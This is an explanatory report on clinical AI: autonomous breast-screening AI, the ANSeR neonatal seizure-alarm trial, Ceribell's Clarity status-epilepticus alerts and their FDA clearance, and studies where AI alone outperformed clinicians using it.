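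*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes such a shift in a test of Google's mammography AI at 12 British sites. The test covered 9,266 cases, and its results did not affect the women's care. The AI's scores differed enough from those in the earlier data that the researchers had to reset the threshold.

A fault that affects only cancers is much harder to detect. A site of this size finds about 150 cancers a year. If its AI started to clear one in ten of them, the site would find 15 fewer a year, but chance alone often moves the annual total by 12 or more. The shortfall would take more than two and a half years to stand out clearly. If the same fault affected all 12 PRAIM sites and Vara pooled their figures, the shortfall would stand out after about three months of screening, but Vara would also have to wait for the clinics to document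 the diagnoses, which can take several more months.

Interval cancers are a more direct sign of missed disease, but they appear over months or years, and someone has to link each diagnosis to the earlier screening. Under ordinary double reading in the MASAI trial, fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer within two years. At that rate, a site with 24,000 screenings a year would have about 40 interval cancers from each year's screenings, too few for staff to detect a small increase quickly.

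Radiologists could also read a random sample of the cleared examinations. At PRAIM's rates, a site that sampled one in ten would find about one cancer every four years. Sampling on that scale might reveal a large failure but would provide little evidence about a small one.

If monitoring mainly looks for change, it may also fail to reveal that an AI has always missed a certain kind of tumour, because those misses are already part of its normal figures. A study that follows women for long enough could find the flaw. Two radiologists might miss these tumours too, but they might also catch some of them.

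Returning a site to full reading protects only the women screened afterwards, unless radiologists also go back and read the images that the AI has already cleared. Even a fault that Vara noticed within a month could affect more than 1,000 cleared women at one site. Most would not have cancer, and the programme would have to decide whether to have radiologists read all their mammograms to find the few who did.

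### Earlier autonomous systems

IDx-DR is an AI that analyses photographs of the eye in a primary care clinic to look for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. The FDA cleared it in 2018, and The Next Web calls it the first autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine.

Unlike Vara's system, IDx-DR reports disease as well as its absence. An eye specialist can correct a false alarm at the follow-up examination, but a false negative may go unnoticed until the patient's next routine check. Vision loss could reveal the error earlier, but by then some of the damage might be permanent.

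ChestLink's task is closer to Vara's, since it reports only normal chest X-rays. *Beyond autonomy* (2026), a commentary from Northwestern University, cites a sensitivity of 99.9% for ChestLink while it reports 36.4% of normal cases by itself. These figures are second-hand. The commentary argues against AI doctors in general but accepts autonomy for low-risk, high-volume tasks such as ChestLink's.

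*Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a 2026 review of several such tools, reports that they had an average sensitivity of 97.8% and cleared an average of 42.3% of X-rays. It cites a sensitivity of 53.6% to 95.5% for radiologists, depending on their experience and the disease. The comparison somewhat favors the AI, because a tool that only sorts normal images from the rest can reach a high sensitivity by sending every doubtful image to a radiologist, who then has to decide what it shows.

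If ChestLink misses something, the patient may still have some protection, because a doctor often orders a chest X-ray to investigate a symptom. If a cough persists after a normal report, the doctor can order another test. Women who come for breast screening seldom have a symptom that would prompt further testing.

### Where readers are scarce

The strongest case for autonomous diagnosis is that some patients would otherwise have no timely diagnosis. A person with diabetes who visits a primary care clinic but never sees an eye specialist can benefit from IDx-DR even if it misses more disease than a specialist would. In breast screening, Vara argues that programmes cannot keep reading every mammogram twice when about 97% are normal, the number of radiologists is shrinking and more age groups are becoming eligible.

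Having AI clear the normal examinations would reduce reading time by a smaller percentage than it reduces the number of examinations to read, because radiologists already read normal ones quickly. In PRAIM's AI group, they spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, clearing 56.7% of examinations would save about 43% of reading time.

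Suppose a region has just enough radiologists to double-read mammograms for 50,000 women a year, and many more women are waiting. The table shows what those radiologists could achieve in the same reading time. It uses PRAIM's detection rates and reading times, and assumes that dropping the second reader means missing 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women, the estimate Lång and colleagues cite.

| Arrangement | Women screened | Cancers found |
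|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists read everyone | 50,000 | 310 |
| One radiologist reads everyone | 100,000 | 580 |
| AI clears normals, two radiologists read the rest | 88,000 | 540 |
| AI clears normals, one radiologist reads the rest | 176,000 | 1,000 |

The third arrangement finds far more cancers than double reading because it reaches more women, but single reading without autonomous AI does slightly better. The large gain comes from combining autonomous clearing with a single reader, which the certificate allows but PRAIM did not study. The region would also need enough machines, radiographers and surgeons for three and a half times as many women.

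In programmes where two readers already check every mammogram, autonomous clearing mainly saves radiologists' time. It would also reduce false alarms, but about ten in every 100,000 women would be diagnosed later. That could still be worthwhile if radiologists used the time saved to examine recalled women sooner.

The places that need autonomous reading most may also find it hardest to run safely. Monitoring works best with complete records of who later developed cancer, and a region without an organised programme may not have them. Its population and machines may also differ from those at the German sites. Vara's last safeguard is a return to full reading by radiologists, which would add about 2,300 readings a month at a PRAIM-sized site with double reading. A region that adopted the AI because it had too few radiologists might have nobody to do them.

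## Seizure detection in newborns: the ANSeR trial

Many neonatal intensive care units can record a sick baby's brain activity (EEG) around the clock, but few have someone on hand who can interpret the recording. The Algorithm for Neonatal Seizure Recognition (ANSeR), developed at University College Cork, sounds an alarm when the recording appears to show a seizure, and leaves diagnosis and treatment to the staff. Staff at the bedside can see the whole recording, so they can check the alarm as long as they can read an EEG.

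### Seizures without visible signs

Each line of an EEG shows how the voltage between two electrodes on the scalp changes over time. In a newborn, a seizure appears as a sudden run of similar waves that evolves over at least ten seconds. Doctors call a seizure electrographic if it shows on the EEG, whether or not the baby moves.

Most newborn seizures are visible only on an EEG, as Pavel, Rennie and colleagues explain in *A machine-learning algorithm for neonatal seizure recognition* (2020). Any outward signs can be as slight as a small limb movement, which is hard to tell from a healthy baby's twitching. After a dose of an antiseizure drug, the movements may stop while the electrical seizures continue, so a doctor without an EEG may think the treatment has worked.

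Reading a newborn's EEG is a specialised skill. The July 2026 review *Neonatal status epilepticus* reports that only a few highly specialised centres offer long EEG monitoring, and that neonatologists (doctors who treat newborns) often decide on treatment from the baby's appearance or from a simpler trace, amplitude-integrated EEG (aEEG). aEEG uses fewer electrodes and compresses hours of recording into a band that staff can read at a glance. A 2025 Cochrane review questioned how well it detects seizures. *Amplitude integrated electroencephalography for neonatal seizure detection* (2026) objects that the review included studies in which staff could not also see the raw EEG.

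*Characterisation of neonatal seizures and their treatment using continuous EEG monitoring* (Rennie, de Vries and colleagues, 2018) shows how often treatment went wrong before the trial, even with an EEG running. Of 214 newborns at six European centres, 75 had seizures. During monitoring, doctors gave antiseizure drugs to 27 babies who had no seizures and gave none to 14 who did. They gave only 11% of the drugs within an hour of the start of a seizure episode. Untreated seizures may add to a brain injury, while unnecessary drugs can harm the developing brain and prolong intensive care.

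### An alarm beside the full trace

ANSeR ran on a laptop connected to the EEG monitor and continuously plotted the probability of a seizure. When the probability passed 0.5, an alarm sounded and a red marker appeared on the aEEG. The full EEG was also on display, so staff could look at the waves that had set off the alarm.

Pavel and colleagues chose a threshold of 0.5 because they feared that frequent false alarms would erode trust in the algorithm and lead staff to silence it. In an earlier test, the algorithm had detected 52.6% of seizures at 0.5, with 0.04 false alarms an hour (about one a day), and 75.0% at 0.3, with 0.36 an hour (almost nine a day). By choosing 0.5, the researchers accepted that it would probably miss nearly half of individual seizures. The INFANT Centre's *From research to real-time care* (2026) describes ANSeR as an "EEG expert at the cot side", which overstates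 how well it detects seizures at this threshold.

### The trial and its results

Eight newborn units in Ireland, the Netherlands, Sweden and the UK took part between February 2015 and February 2017. The researchers randomly assigned 264 babies to EEG with ANSeR or EEG alone. The babies were at or near full term and had suspected seizures or a high risk of them. The analysis included 258 of them. About half had a brain injury from a lack of oxygen or blood flow around birth.

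Every hour, staff recorded on a form whether they had recognised a seizure. Two experts later read each EEG in full without knowing which group the baby was in, and a seizure counted only if their markings overlapped for at least 30 seconds. The trial therefore measured how well staff recognised seizures with or without the algorithm's help, and did not directly measure the algorithm's accuracy.

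| | With ANSeR | EEG alone | Difference in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies with seizures whom staff identified (sensitivity) | 26 of 32 (81.3%) | 34 of 38 (89.5%) | −8.2 (−25.0 to 7.7) |
| Babies without seizures whom staff cleared (specificity) | 81 of 96 (84.4%) | 82 of 92 (89.1%) | −4.8 (−14.1 to 4.6) |
| Babies identified by staff who had no seizures (false detection rate) | 15 of 41 (36.6%) | 10 of 44 (22.7%) | 13.9 (−5.2 to 32.7) |
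| Hours with seizures that staff recognised | 177 of 268 (66.0%) | 177 of 391 (45.3%) | 20.8 (3.6 to 37.1) |
| Hours marked by staff that had no seizures | 97 of 247 (39.3%) | 80 of 214 (37.4%) | 1.9 (−14.0 to 18.6) |
| Babies with seizures given an inappropriate drug dose | 12 of 32 (37.5%) | 12 of 38 (31.6%) | 5.9 (−14.0 to 26.3) |
| Babies without seizures given an inappropriate drug dose | 10 of 96 (10.4%) | 4 of 92 (4.3%) | 6.1 (−0.3 to 13.5) |

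A dose counted as inappropriate if the experts had found no seizure in that hour or the hour before.

The algorithm did not help staff identify which babies had seizures. All three measures of this were slightly worse with ANSeR, though chance could explain each difference. The algorithm helped staff recognise when seizures were happening, but the gain of 20.8 points fell short of the 25 the researchers had designed the trial to detect. *Validating an SVM based neonatal seizure detection algorithm for generalizability* (2022), which presents a different detector, calls ANSeR's performance in the trial "underwhelming".

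These results are compatible because staff had to mark only one hour, or give one dose, for a baby to count as identified, so a baby with many seizures gave them many chances. If staff recognised 45% of seizure hours, each independently of the others, they would identify more than 99% of babies with eight seizure hours but only 45% of babies with one. An alarm can therefore improve identification mainly in babies who have few or short seizures, and these babies are hard for the algorithm to identify too. All six babies whom staff missed in the ANSeR group had seizures totalling 40 minutes or less.

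Recognising more of the hours with seizures could still matter, because a doctor who knows that seizures have returned can give another dose. Babies with more seizure activity also tend to have worse development later. But the trial did not show that ANSeR reduced seizures. Among babies with seizures, the median duration was 32 minutes in the ANSeR group and 47 minutes in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance.

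The increase in recognised hours may also be partly due to better record-keeping, because staff in a busy unit don't always fill in a form and an alarm reminds them to. The researchers reduced this problem by also counting an hour as recognised if staff gave a drug during that hour or the next, but some seizures that staff noticed and didn't treat could still have gone unrecorded.

### A larger gain at weekends

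After the trial, the researchers compared weekdays with weekends. On weekdays, staff recognised 63.5% of seizure hours with ANSeR and 46.8% without it. At weekends, they recognised 73.2% with it and 36.7% without it, so the gain was more than twice as large (p = 0.038 for the difference between the gains).

Pavel and colleagues suggest that the algorithm helped more when fewer EEG specialists were at work. If so, it might help most in units that have no specialists, whereas the units in the trial were experienced with EEG. But the researchers had not planned this weekend analysis in advance, and only 13 babies in one group and 10 in the other had seizures at a weekend. Specialists are also scarce at night, yet the gain was no larger at night (18.9 points) than during the day (22.9), which is some evidence against the explanation.

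### How staff handled false alarms

The trial report doesn't give the number of false alarms from ANSeR or describe how staff responded to each one. In the earlier test, the algorithm gave 0.04 false alarms an hour. At that rate, it would have given about 270 during the ANSeR group's 6,747 hours of monitoring. Staff in that group wrongly marked 97 hours as containing seizures. Staff without the algorithm wrongly marked 80 hours in slightly more monitoring time, so the alarms may have added only about 20 wrongly marked hours. Several false alarms could have fallen in the same hour, and the rate in the trial may have differed from the earlier one. Even so, staff probably did not accept most of the false alarms.

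Staff may have rejected some of the false alarms for the wrong reason. A nurse who ignores every alarm will reject all the false ones, but also the correct ones. ANSeR gave no alarm for two of the six babies whose seizures staff missed. It apparently gave one for the other four, and the researchers think staff missed those seizures because they were short. Staff may have looked at the trace and disagreed with the alarm, or they may not have looked.

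The evidence on drugs is less reassuring than the paper's conclusion that ANSeR did not lead to unnecessary medication. The paper's summary reports inappropriate doses only for babies with seizures, 37.5% of whom received one in the ANSeR group and 31.6% in the other. Among babies without seizures, who are most at risk from a false alarm, staff gave an inappropriate dose to 10 in the ANSeR group and 4 in the other. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The confidence interval runs from no effect to about one extra baby in seven receiving a drug unnecessarily, and a much larger trial would be needed to tell whether ANSeR has this effect.

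### If the alarm had triggered treatment

ANSeR's false alarms show how much the staff's check limited unnecessary treatment. The 96 babies without seizures in the ANSeR group were monitored for roughly 5,000 hours in total. At 0.04 false alarms an hour, that makes about 200 false alarms. If each had automatically triggered a drug dose, which no one in the trial proposed, these babies would have received about 200 unnecessary doses, compared with the 11 inappropriate doses that staff gave them.

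A more careful rule might allow only one automatic dose per baby. If the false alarms were spread at random, nearly nine in ten of the 96 babies would still have received a drug they didn't need. False alarms probably cluster in babies with poor recordings, so the true share would be lower. Even if only a third of the babies had a false alarm, 32 babies rather than 10 would have received a drug.

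Automatic treatment would have been faster, and it would have reached the four babies whom staff apparently missed despite an alarm. But it would have required a much more accurate algorithm, because it would have removed the clinician's look at the EEG, which may be the only check between a false alarm and a sedating drug. In breast screening, by contrast, a woman with a false alarm has more tests before anyone treats her.

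### Newer algorithms

The software has improved since the ANSeR trial, which was an early test. Hogan, Mathieson and colleagues (2025) describe a newer algorithm from Cork in *Scaling convolutional neural networks achieves expert level seizure detection in neonatal EEG*. They trained and tested it on more than 50,000 hours of single-channel EEG from 202 newborns, then validated it on two separate sets of recordings, from 51 and 79 other newborns, which several experts had marked for seizures.

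Researchers can test a claim of expert-level performance by replacing one of the human readers with the algorithm and checking whether members of the group still agree with each other as much. In the original version of this test, the algorithm passes if the confidence interval for the change in agreement includes zero. A small set of recordings gives a wide interval, which makes the test easier to pass.

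Other common measures can also make an algorithm look better than it is. Kljajic, O'Toole and colleagues (2025), in *Honest and Reliable Evaluation and Expert Equivalence Testing of Automated Neonatal Seizure Detection*, point out that one large set of newborn EEGs had about 50 times as much recording without seizures as with them. If a hypothetical algorithm correctly labelled 90% of the seizure time and 95% of the rest, only 26% of the time it labelled as seizure would be correct. The imbalance was greater in *Validation of a new algorithm for automated seizure detection in neonates*, a conference abstract, where 3,849 hours of EEG contained less than 14 hours of seizures. There, about 6% of the time the same algorithm labelled as seizure would be correct. Two of the researchers on Kljajic's paper work for CergenX, a Dublin company involved in the newer Cork algorithm.

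In November 2025, the FDA (2025) cleared a newer algorithm, from the American company Ceribell, for babies under one year old, including those born prematurely. It notifies staff when seizures take up at least 10%, 50% or 90% of the time. On recordings from 713 babies, it detected 91% of the episodes that reached the 10% level. At that level, it gave one false alert every six and a half hours in newborns around full term and one every three hours in premature babies. Both rates are well above the one a day that ANSeR's developers chose because they feared staff would start ignoring alerts, although the two systems define an alert differently.

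The clearance also allows Ceribell to update the algorithm under an agreed plan. The test for the current version required the false alert rate to be reliably below 0.446 an hour. If the same limit applies to updates, a new version could give nearly twice as many false alerts as the current one and still pass. Staff would then have to relearn how far to trust it.

None of these studies measured how staff respond to a wrong alert. ANSeR was still the only published multicentre randomised trial of automated seizure detection in newborns, according to the 2024 review *Acute symptomatic seizures in newborns*. A smaller Australian study, ELITE, is designed to test another algorithm on 40 babies in Brisbane and had enrolled four by February 2025. According to its registration, ANZCTR's *Electroencephalography in the Neonate* (2023), clinicians will not see the EEG, so the study will compare the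 algorithm with neurologists without involving the staff at the cot.

Future alerts that predict seizures may be harder for staff to check than alerts that detect them. *Short-horizon neonatal seizure prediction using EEG-based deep learning* (Kim, Amorim and colleagues, 2025) used recordings from 132 newborns to study whether software could predict a seizure minutes before it starts. When ANSeR sounds an alarm, a trained reader can look for the seizure on the EEG trace. After a prediction, there may be nothing to see yet, and if a doctor gives a drug and no seizure follows, nobody will know whether the drug prevented one or the software was wrong.

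## Bedside seizure alerts when nobody present can read the EEG

The newborn units in the ANSeR trial were familiar with EEG, so their staff could compare an alarm with the trace. Many emergency departments and adult intensive care units have nobody on duty who can do that, especially at night. Ceribell, whose infant seizure detector the FDA cleared in 2025, sells a portable EEG for such places. A nurse or doctor fits it, and an algorithm called Clarity sounds an alert if the recording looks like status epilepticus (a prolonged seizure, or a run of seizures without recovery between them). The staff can look at the recording, but most of them can't tell from it whether the alert is correct.

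### How the alert works

The device is a headband with ten electrodes, connected to a pocket-sized recorder that also sends the EEG to an online portal where a neurologist can read it. Clarity checks each ten-second stretch of the recording for seizure activity and calculates the seizure burden, which is the percentage of stretches in the last five minutes in which it detected any. The recorder notifies staff when the burden reaches 10% or 50%. At 90%, or 27 of the 30 stretches, it warns of possible status epilepticus.

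Staff use the alert because they often can't recognise these seizures by looking at the patient. A patient having a nonconvulsive seizure may only be confused, have trouble speaking or twitch slightly, according to Madakadze and McGill's Canadian review of the device. An ordinary EEG takes time to arrange. *Utility of Rapid Response EEG* cites a guideline that continuous EEG should start within an hour once a doctor considers status epilepticus, but even hospitals with technicians on duty around the clock typically take 2.7 to 4.8 hours. A neurologist then has to read the recording. Ceribell told the FDA that this can take 12 to 24 hours, a figure that favours its product.

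The portable device shortens the first delay. *Point-of-Care Electroencephalography in Acute Neurological Care* describes a community hospital where emergency doctors and nurses fitted the device themselves. Recording began a median of 1.2 hours after the patient arrived, and 55% of the recordings took place outside normal working hours. The algorithm is meant to shorten the second delay.

### About one alert in four is right

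The main validation study, *Monitoring the Burden of Seizures and Highly Epileptiform Patterns in Critical Care*, tested Clarity on recordings from 353 adults. Neurologists identified status epilepticus in nine of them, and Clarity gave an alert for all nine.

Accounts of its false alerts differ because they describe two versions of the algorithm. The version in the published paper gave 24 false alerts among the other 344 patients, a specificity of 93.0%, so 9 of its 33 alerts (27%) were right. *Artificial Intelligence Algorithm for Detecting Status Epilepticus and Measuring Seizure Burden* (Kamousi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) reports results from a newer version on the same 353 recordings. That version gave 13 false alerts, a specificity of 96.2%, and 9 of its 22 alerts (40.9%) were right. All six authors worked for Ceribell. They don't report whether the developers had used these recordings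 to improve the algorithm. If the developers had, the gain would look larger than it would be on new patients.

Most later results have been closer to the older figure. *Accuracy of Seizure Burden Monitoring and Detection of Status Epilepticus* (Parvizi, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested version 8 on 1,340 adult recordings, and *Pediatric Clarity* (Gupta, Puranik and colleagues, 2025) tested a version for children. In *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* (Alsherbini, Armenta Salas and colleagues, 2026), five to seven experts read each of 604 adult recordings. Two smaller studies come from community hospitals: *Real-World Performance of Clarity, an Automated Seizure Detection Algorithm* (Armenta Salas, Dorriz and colleagues, 2023) and *AI-Based Detection of Seizure and Nonconvulsive Status Epilepticus in a Community Hospital*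 (Shivamurthy, Criscuolo and colleagues, 2025).

| Study | Recordings | Status epilepticus | Detected | False alerts | Alerts that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parvizi and colleagues | 1,340 | 25 | 24 | about 68 | 26% |
| Gupta and colleagues (children) | 644 | 18 | 17 | 43 | 28% |
| Alsherbini and colleagues | 604 | 8 | 7 | 36 | 16% |
| Armenta Salas and colleagues | 317 | 7 | 6 | 4 | 60% |
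| Shivamurthy and colleagues | 166 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 17% |

Ceribell funded or co-wrote all five studies. The number of false alerts in the largest is a calculation from its specificity of 94.8%.

Most alerts are wrong because status epilepticus is rare in the patients who wear the headband. In these studies, at most 3% of recordings showed it. Runcie (2026) cites a centre that found the nonconvulsive form in 5% of emergency patients with an altered mental state who had an EEG. At that rate, about half of the alerts from the largest study's algorithm would be right (48 correct and 49 false per 1,000 patients).

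The alert is therefore more useful if staff choose patients carefully, which they don't always do. Sheikh, Haynes and colleagues (2025), in *Utility of Rapid-Response EEG's Seizure Detection Algorithm*, reviewed 83 recordings from a Virginia hospital with no neurologist on site. At least 47% of the patients were awake and in their usual mental state. Madakadze and McGill describe a study in which teaching emergency staff when to order the test did not change their ordering habits.

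### What the false alerts showed

Many false alerts come from EEGs that are abnormal in other ways. All 13 false alerts in Kamousi's study showed highly epileptiform patterns, such as sharp waves that repeat at regular intervals. These patterns resemble seizures, and doctors sometimes treat them with antiseizure drugs. A false alert of this kind can still help by getting a neurologist to look at the patient sooner.

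Alsherbini and colleagues argue that 34 of their 36 false alerts were not erroneous in any clinically meaningful sense, but that doesn't make the alerts correct diagnoses. By their own breakdown, only 20 of the 36 recordings showed short seizures or highly epileptiform patterns, while 13 showed significant slowing. Slowing is common in patients with disturbed brain function, and elsewhere the paper groups it with normal recordings as having no epileptiform abnormality. It may need investigation, but it isn't by itself a reason to give an antiseizure drug. When the researchers asked the experts whether they would treat each patient, many hesitated to answer without knowing the patient's history.

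In children, 12 of the 43 false alerts came from short seizures, 16 from highly epileptiform patterns, 7 from rhythmic patterns or other abnormalities, and 8 from normal recordings. About 28 of the 43 occurred in the 242 recordings from children aged one to seven, which made up little more than a third of all recordings. In the Virginia hospital, blinking and chewing caused false detections at burdens between 20% and 90%. A nurse who can't read an EEG might still guess the cause when a patient is chewing, but would have no such clue when the cause is an unusual background rhythm.

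Experts also disagree about what counts as status epilepticus. When Alsherbini's group formed every possible panel of three from five of its readers, the panels found between 4 and 18 cases in the same 604 recordings. Some of Clarity's apparent errors may therefore depend on which panel judged the recording. But Clarity still gave 28 false alerts and two correct ones among the 582 recordings on which at least 80% of readers agreed.

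### Seizures that Clarity missed

Hospital researchers have found more misses than the company's studies suggest. Practical Neurology's *Rapid Response EEG Shows Class II Evidence for Reliably Detecting Status Epilepticus* (2025) describes AccuRASE, a study of recordings from Yale New Haven Hospital and two affiliated hospitals. Despite the headline, Clarity reached the 90% burden in only 43% of cases. The confidence interval runs from 10% to 82%, which is consistent with three cases out of seven, so the true figure is very uncertain. The recordings date from 2019 to 2021, and newer versions of Clarity may do better.

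The definition of status epilepticus may explain part of the shortfall. Under the American Clinical Neurophysiology Society's criteria, an EEG shows status epilepticus if a seizure lasts at least ten minutes or seizures take up at least 20% of any hour. A patient who had a one-minute seizure every five minutes would meet the second criterion, but the seizure burden would stay at about 20% and never trigger the 90% alert. With the alert threshold at 10%, Clarity detected 86% of cases in AccuRASE, but only 11% of the recordings it flagged showed status epilepticus.

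In *Evaluation of Automated Seizure Detection Measurements in Cardiac Arrest Patients*, Villamar, Ayub and Koenig report on 21 patients monitored after cardiac arrest at a Rhode Island hospital. Four had multiple seizures, and two of those four had status epilepticus. Clarity showed a seizure burden of 0% throughout all these events, so the threshold can't explain the misses.

Some of the algorithm's developers replied in *Gaining Clarity on the Claritɣ Algorithm* (Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues, 2023). They pointed out that seizures after cardiac arrest are also hard for experts to read, that Clarity had performed correctly in hundreds of other cases at Villamar's institution, and that a newer version did better on two of the missed cases. They also wrote that Clarity was built to measure a high seizure burden, not to find every brief seizure. This last point is a fair answer for brief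 seizures, but not for the two patients with status epilepticus.

### The harm from each error

After a false alert, a doctor may give an antiseizure drug to a patient who doesn't need it. These drugs can sedate a patient heavily enough to require a breathing tube, which can lengthen the hospital stay. A small hospital may also send the patient to a distant one for a full EEG, at some cost and distress to the family.

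If Clarity shows a low seizure burden during a seizure, the doctor may stop looking for one. Prolonged seizures can injure the brain and become harder to stop with drugs. Ceribell's *Brain Matters* (2026) describes a study of 359 recordings in which a higher seizure burden was associated with higher odds of severe disability or death. Badly injured brains also produce more seizures, so this association doesn't show how much earlier treatment would help.

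For an individual patient, missing status epilepticus is usually worse than a false alert, but false alerts are far more common. Parvizi's 1,340 recordings included about 68 false alerts and one missed case. A neurologist normally reads the recording later and can correct either error, but by then the patient may have been sedated because of a false alert or had many hours of untreated seizures.

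Ceribell argued to the FDA that a missed seizure leaves the patient "no worse off" than without the device, because the doctor would otherwise have had no EEG result and can still treat on other grounds. This assumes that the result doesn't influence the doctor. Yet the company also says that a negative result can spare a patient unnecessary drugs, which it lists as a benefit. A wrong negative result can therefore also lead a doctor not to treat.

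### A clearance to diagnose

In May 2023, the FDA cleared the Ceribell Status Epilepticus Monitor (K223504). This software runs alongside the five-minute burden measure and applies the Society's definition of status epilepticus. It outputs either "detected" or "not detected".

The clearance's wording is unusual for a seizure detector. Innolitics' *Ceribell Status Epilepticus Monitor* (2023) describes the software as "indicated for the diagnosis of Electrographic Status Epilepticus" in adults at risk of seizures. The clinician uses the diagnosis with other information to choose a treatment. The software does not replace a qualified clinician's review of the EEG for any other abnormal pattern, which implies that staff may act on a diagnosis of status epilepticus before an expert reviews the recording. Ceribell's summary describes this as the device's greatest benefit.

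Ceribell's older seizure detector has the narrower purpose of marking parts of the EEG that may contain seizures, to help qualified practitioners assess them. It provides no "diagnostic conclusion", and its notifications can't replace an expert watching the EEG in real time. Ceribell's *Indications, Safety & Warnings* gives the same limits for the child and infant versions. A newer clearance, described in Innolitics' *K260998* (2026), also covers marks on the trace and requires clinicians to refer to the original waves for the final diagnosis.

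The FDA nevertheless cleared the diagnostic monitor as "substantially equivalent" to the older detector. This route requires a company to show that its device is as safe and effective as one already on sale, but not that patients do better with it. Ceribell argued that both products detect seizures in a similar way and that the new one only adds a rule for deciding when seizures amount to status epilepticus. That rule may be a small addition, but it gives staff a diagnosis that previously required an expert.

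The evidence for the clearance was also limited. The monitor detected all ten cases among 350 patients, which is compatible with a true sensitivity as low as 72%. It also gave 21 false alerts, so only 10 of its 31 alerts (32%) were correct, though 19 of the false alerts came from recordings that showed seizures or other epileptiform activity. The data probably came from the 353-patient study. That study and the FDA summary both drew on six hospitals and found seizures or epileptiform patterns in 104 patients. Their totals differ only by three patients without such patterns, which matches the three exclusions reported in the summary.

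Ceribell has described its software inconsistently in public. Two months after the clearance, Parvizi, Gururangan and colleagues wrote that Clarity was "never designed to replace trained clinicians". In November, Healio (2023) reported that the company claimed its product was the first acute care device with an FDA indication for "standalone diagnosis".

In practice, the monitor combines autonomous and assistive use. Until a neurologist reads the EEG, the software's interpretation may be the only one available. In that case, the doctor at the bedside decides whether to treat the patient based on a diagnosis that no clinician has checked.

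### What a doctor can check without reading the EEG

A doctor who can't read the EEG can still compare the alert with the patient's condition. The protocol at Shivamurthy's hospital in Connecticut relies on this comparison. If the seizure burden reaches 90% and the doctor strongly suspects seizures, staff start treatment and ask a neurologist to review the EEG. Otherwise, a neurologist reads the recording urgently or as a routine case. The one patient with status epilepticus received a drug within 30 minutes of the burden passing 90%. Staff also treated some patients with false alerts, after a neurologist had advised on their cases.

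The table compares estimated results for such a rule and the alternatives in 1,000 patients, 19 of whom have status epilepticus. The estimates for the alert use its accuracy in the 1,340 recordings. Those for bedside judgement use a study of 181 patients that Madakadze and McGill describe, in which doctors without an EEG had a sensitivity of 77.8% and a specificity of 63.9% for seizures.

| Staff treat before a neurologist reads the EEG if | Status epilepticus treated early, of 19 | Others treated, of 981 |
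|---|---|---|
| Never (they wait) | 0 | 0 |
| The doctor suspects seizures | 15 | 354 |
| Clarity gives an alert | 18 | 51 |
| Both | 14 | 18 |

On these figures, treating on the alert alone is much better than relying on bedside judgement. Requiring the doctor to agree with the alert before treating prevents about 33 unnecessary treatments but delays treatment for four more patients with status epilepticus. The last row assumes that the doctor and the algorithm make errors independently. Patients with abnormal EEGs probably also look more ill, so the doctor would reject fewer false alerts than the row shows. The bedside figures also cover seizures in general, not just status epilepticus, and doctors would not treat every patient they suspected of having a seizure.

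Waiting avoids all the unnecessary treatment, but on Ceribell's estimate it could leave 19 patients untreated for 12 to 24 hours. If a neurologist could read the EEG through the portal within minutes, waiting would do much less harm and there would be little reason to treat on the alert alone. The value of an unchecked diagnosis therefore depends on how long the hospital would have to wait for a neurologist to check it.

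Doctors may also ignore the algorithm and wait for the expert. *Clarity Interpretation of Ceribell Rapid Response Electroencephalography Use Shows Limited Influence* (Connerney, Lami and colleagues, 2023) studied 82 patients in a Los Angeles emergency department. A higher seizure burden reported by the algorithm, Clarity, was not associated with changes in treatment, whereas abnormal findings by a neurophysiologist (a doctor who specialises in reading EEGs) led to more treatment and monitoring. Waiting protects patients from false alerts but loses the time the algorithm was meant to save.

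Staff who can't read the EEG are also poorly placed to report the algorithm's errors. *One-year Summary of Real-world Feedback Cases* (Alsherbini, Puranik and colleagues, 2024) covers the recordings on which users had disagreed with Clarity. Users submitted 233 of more than 50,000 recordings, and experts judged that 71 were false alerts and 7 were missed cases of status epilepticus. At the false alert rates in the adult studies above, 50,000 recordings would produce roughly 600 to 3,000 false alerts. Neurologists may have noticed many of the unreported ones, but the small number of reports is still weak evidence that the algorithm is accurate.

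A hospital without its own experts could ask a remote neurologist to read only the recordings with an alert. The neurologist would have about 69 urgent readings per 1,000 patients and could stop many of the false alerts from leading to treatment, but might also reject some correct ones. In the 604-recording study, individual experts had a median sensitivity of 60% when compared with the majority of the others. That figure comes from very few cases, and the experts had no information about the patients. A neurologist who can speak to the doctor at the bedside should do better, because the doctor can examine the patient.

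## Studies in which the AI alone did better than the clinician using it

A doctor who can't read an EEG is unlikely to correct a false seizure alert. A radiologist can check everything the AI has analysed in a chest X-ray, but the check can still do harm if the AI is more accurate. When the two disagree on a yes-or-no question, the more accurate one is more often right.

If an AI is right in 900 of 1,000 cases and a clinician in 800 (invented numbers), and they disagree on 200, the AI is right in 150 of those and the clinician in 50. A clinician who never changed their own answer would correct 50 of the AI's errors and add 150 new ones. To improve on the AI, the clinician has to be right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. The break-even formula for missed disease is based on the same reasoning.

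### Radiologists who saw the AI's predictions and did no better

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran an experiment with 227 professional radiologists and the chest X-rays of 324 past patients. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on about 224,000 X-rays and gave a probability for each abnormality. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists saw these probabilities and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI never used.

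Some radiologists read the same patients' X-rays with and without the AI, which showed how its prediction changed each radiologist's opinion of a given X-ray. Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so the study measured accuracy as agreement with the pooled opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Radiologists who saw its predictions moved their assessments about 18% closer to them, but their average accuracy did not improve, and they took 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%.

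The average combines two opposite effects. The AI's prediction improved the radiologists' readings when the AI was confident that an abnormality was absent, but made them worse when the probability it gave was in the middle of the range. Even in the cases where the prediction helped, the AI alone did better than the radiologists using it.

The radiologists in the experiment had little time to learn how the AI behaved. They saw 50 example cases beforehand, whereas the radiologists in the MASAI mammography trial used their AI for about 20 months. Results also varied among the radiologists, and 48% of them improved with the AI.

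### Too little weight, and the same evidence counted twice

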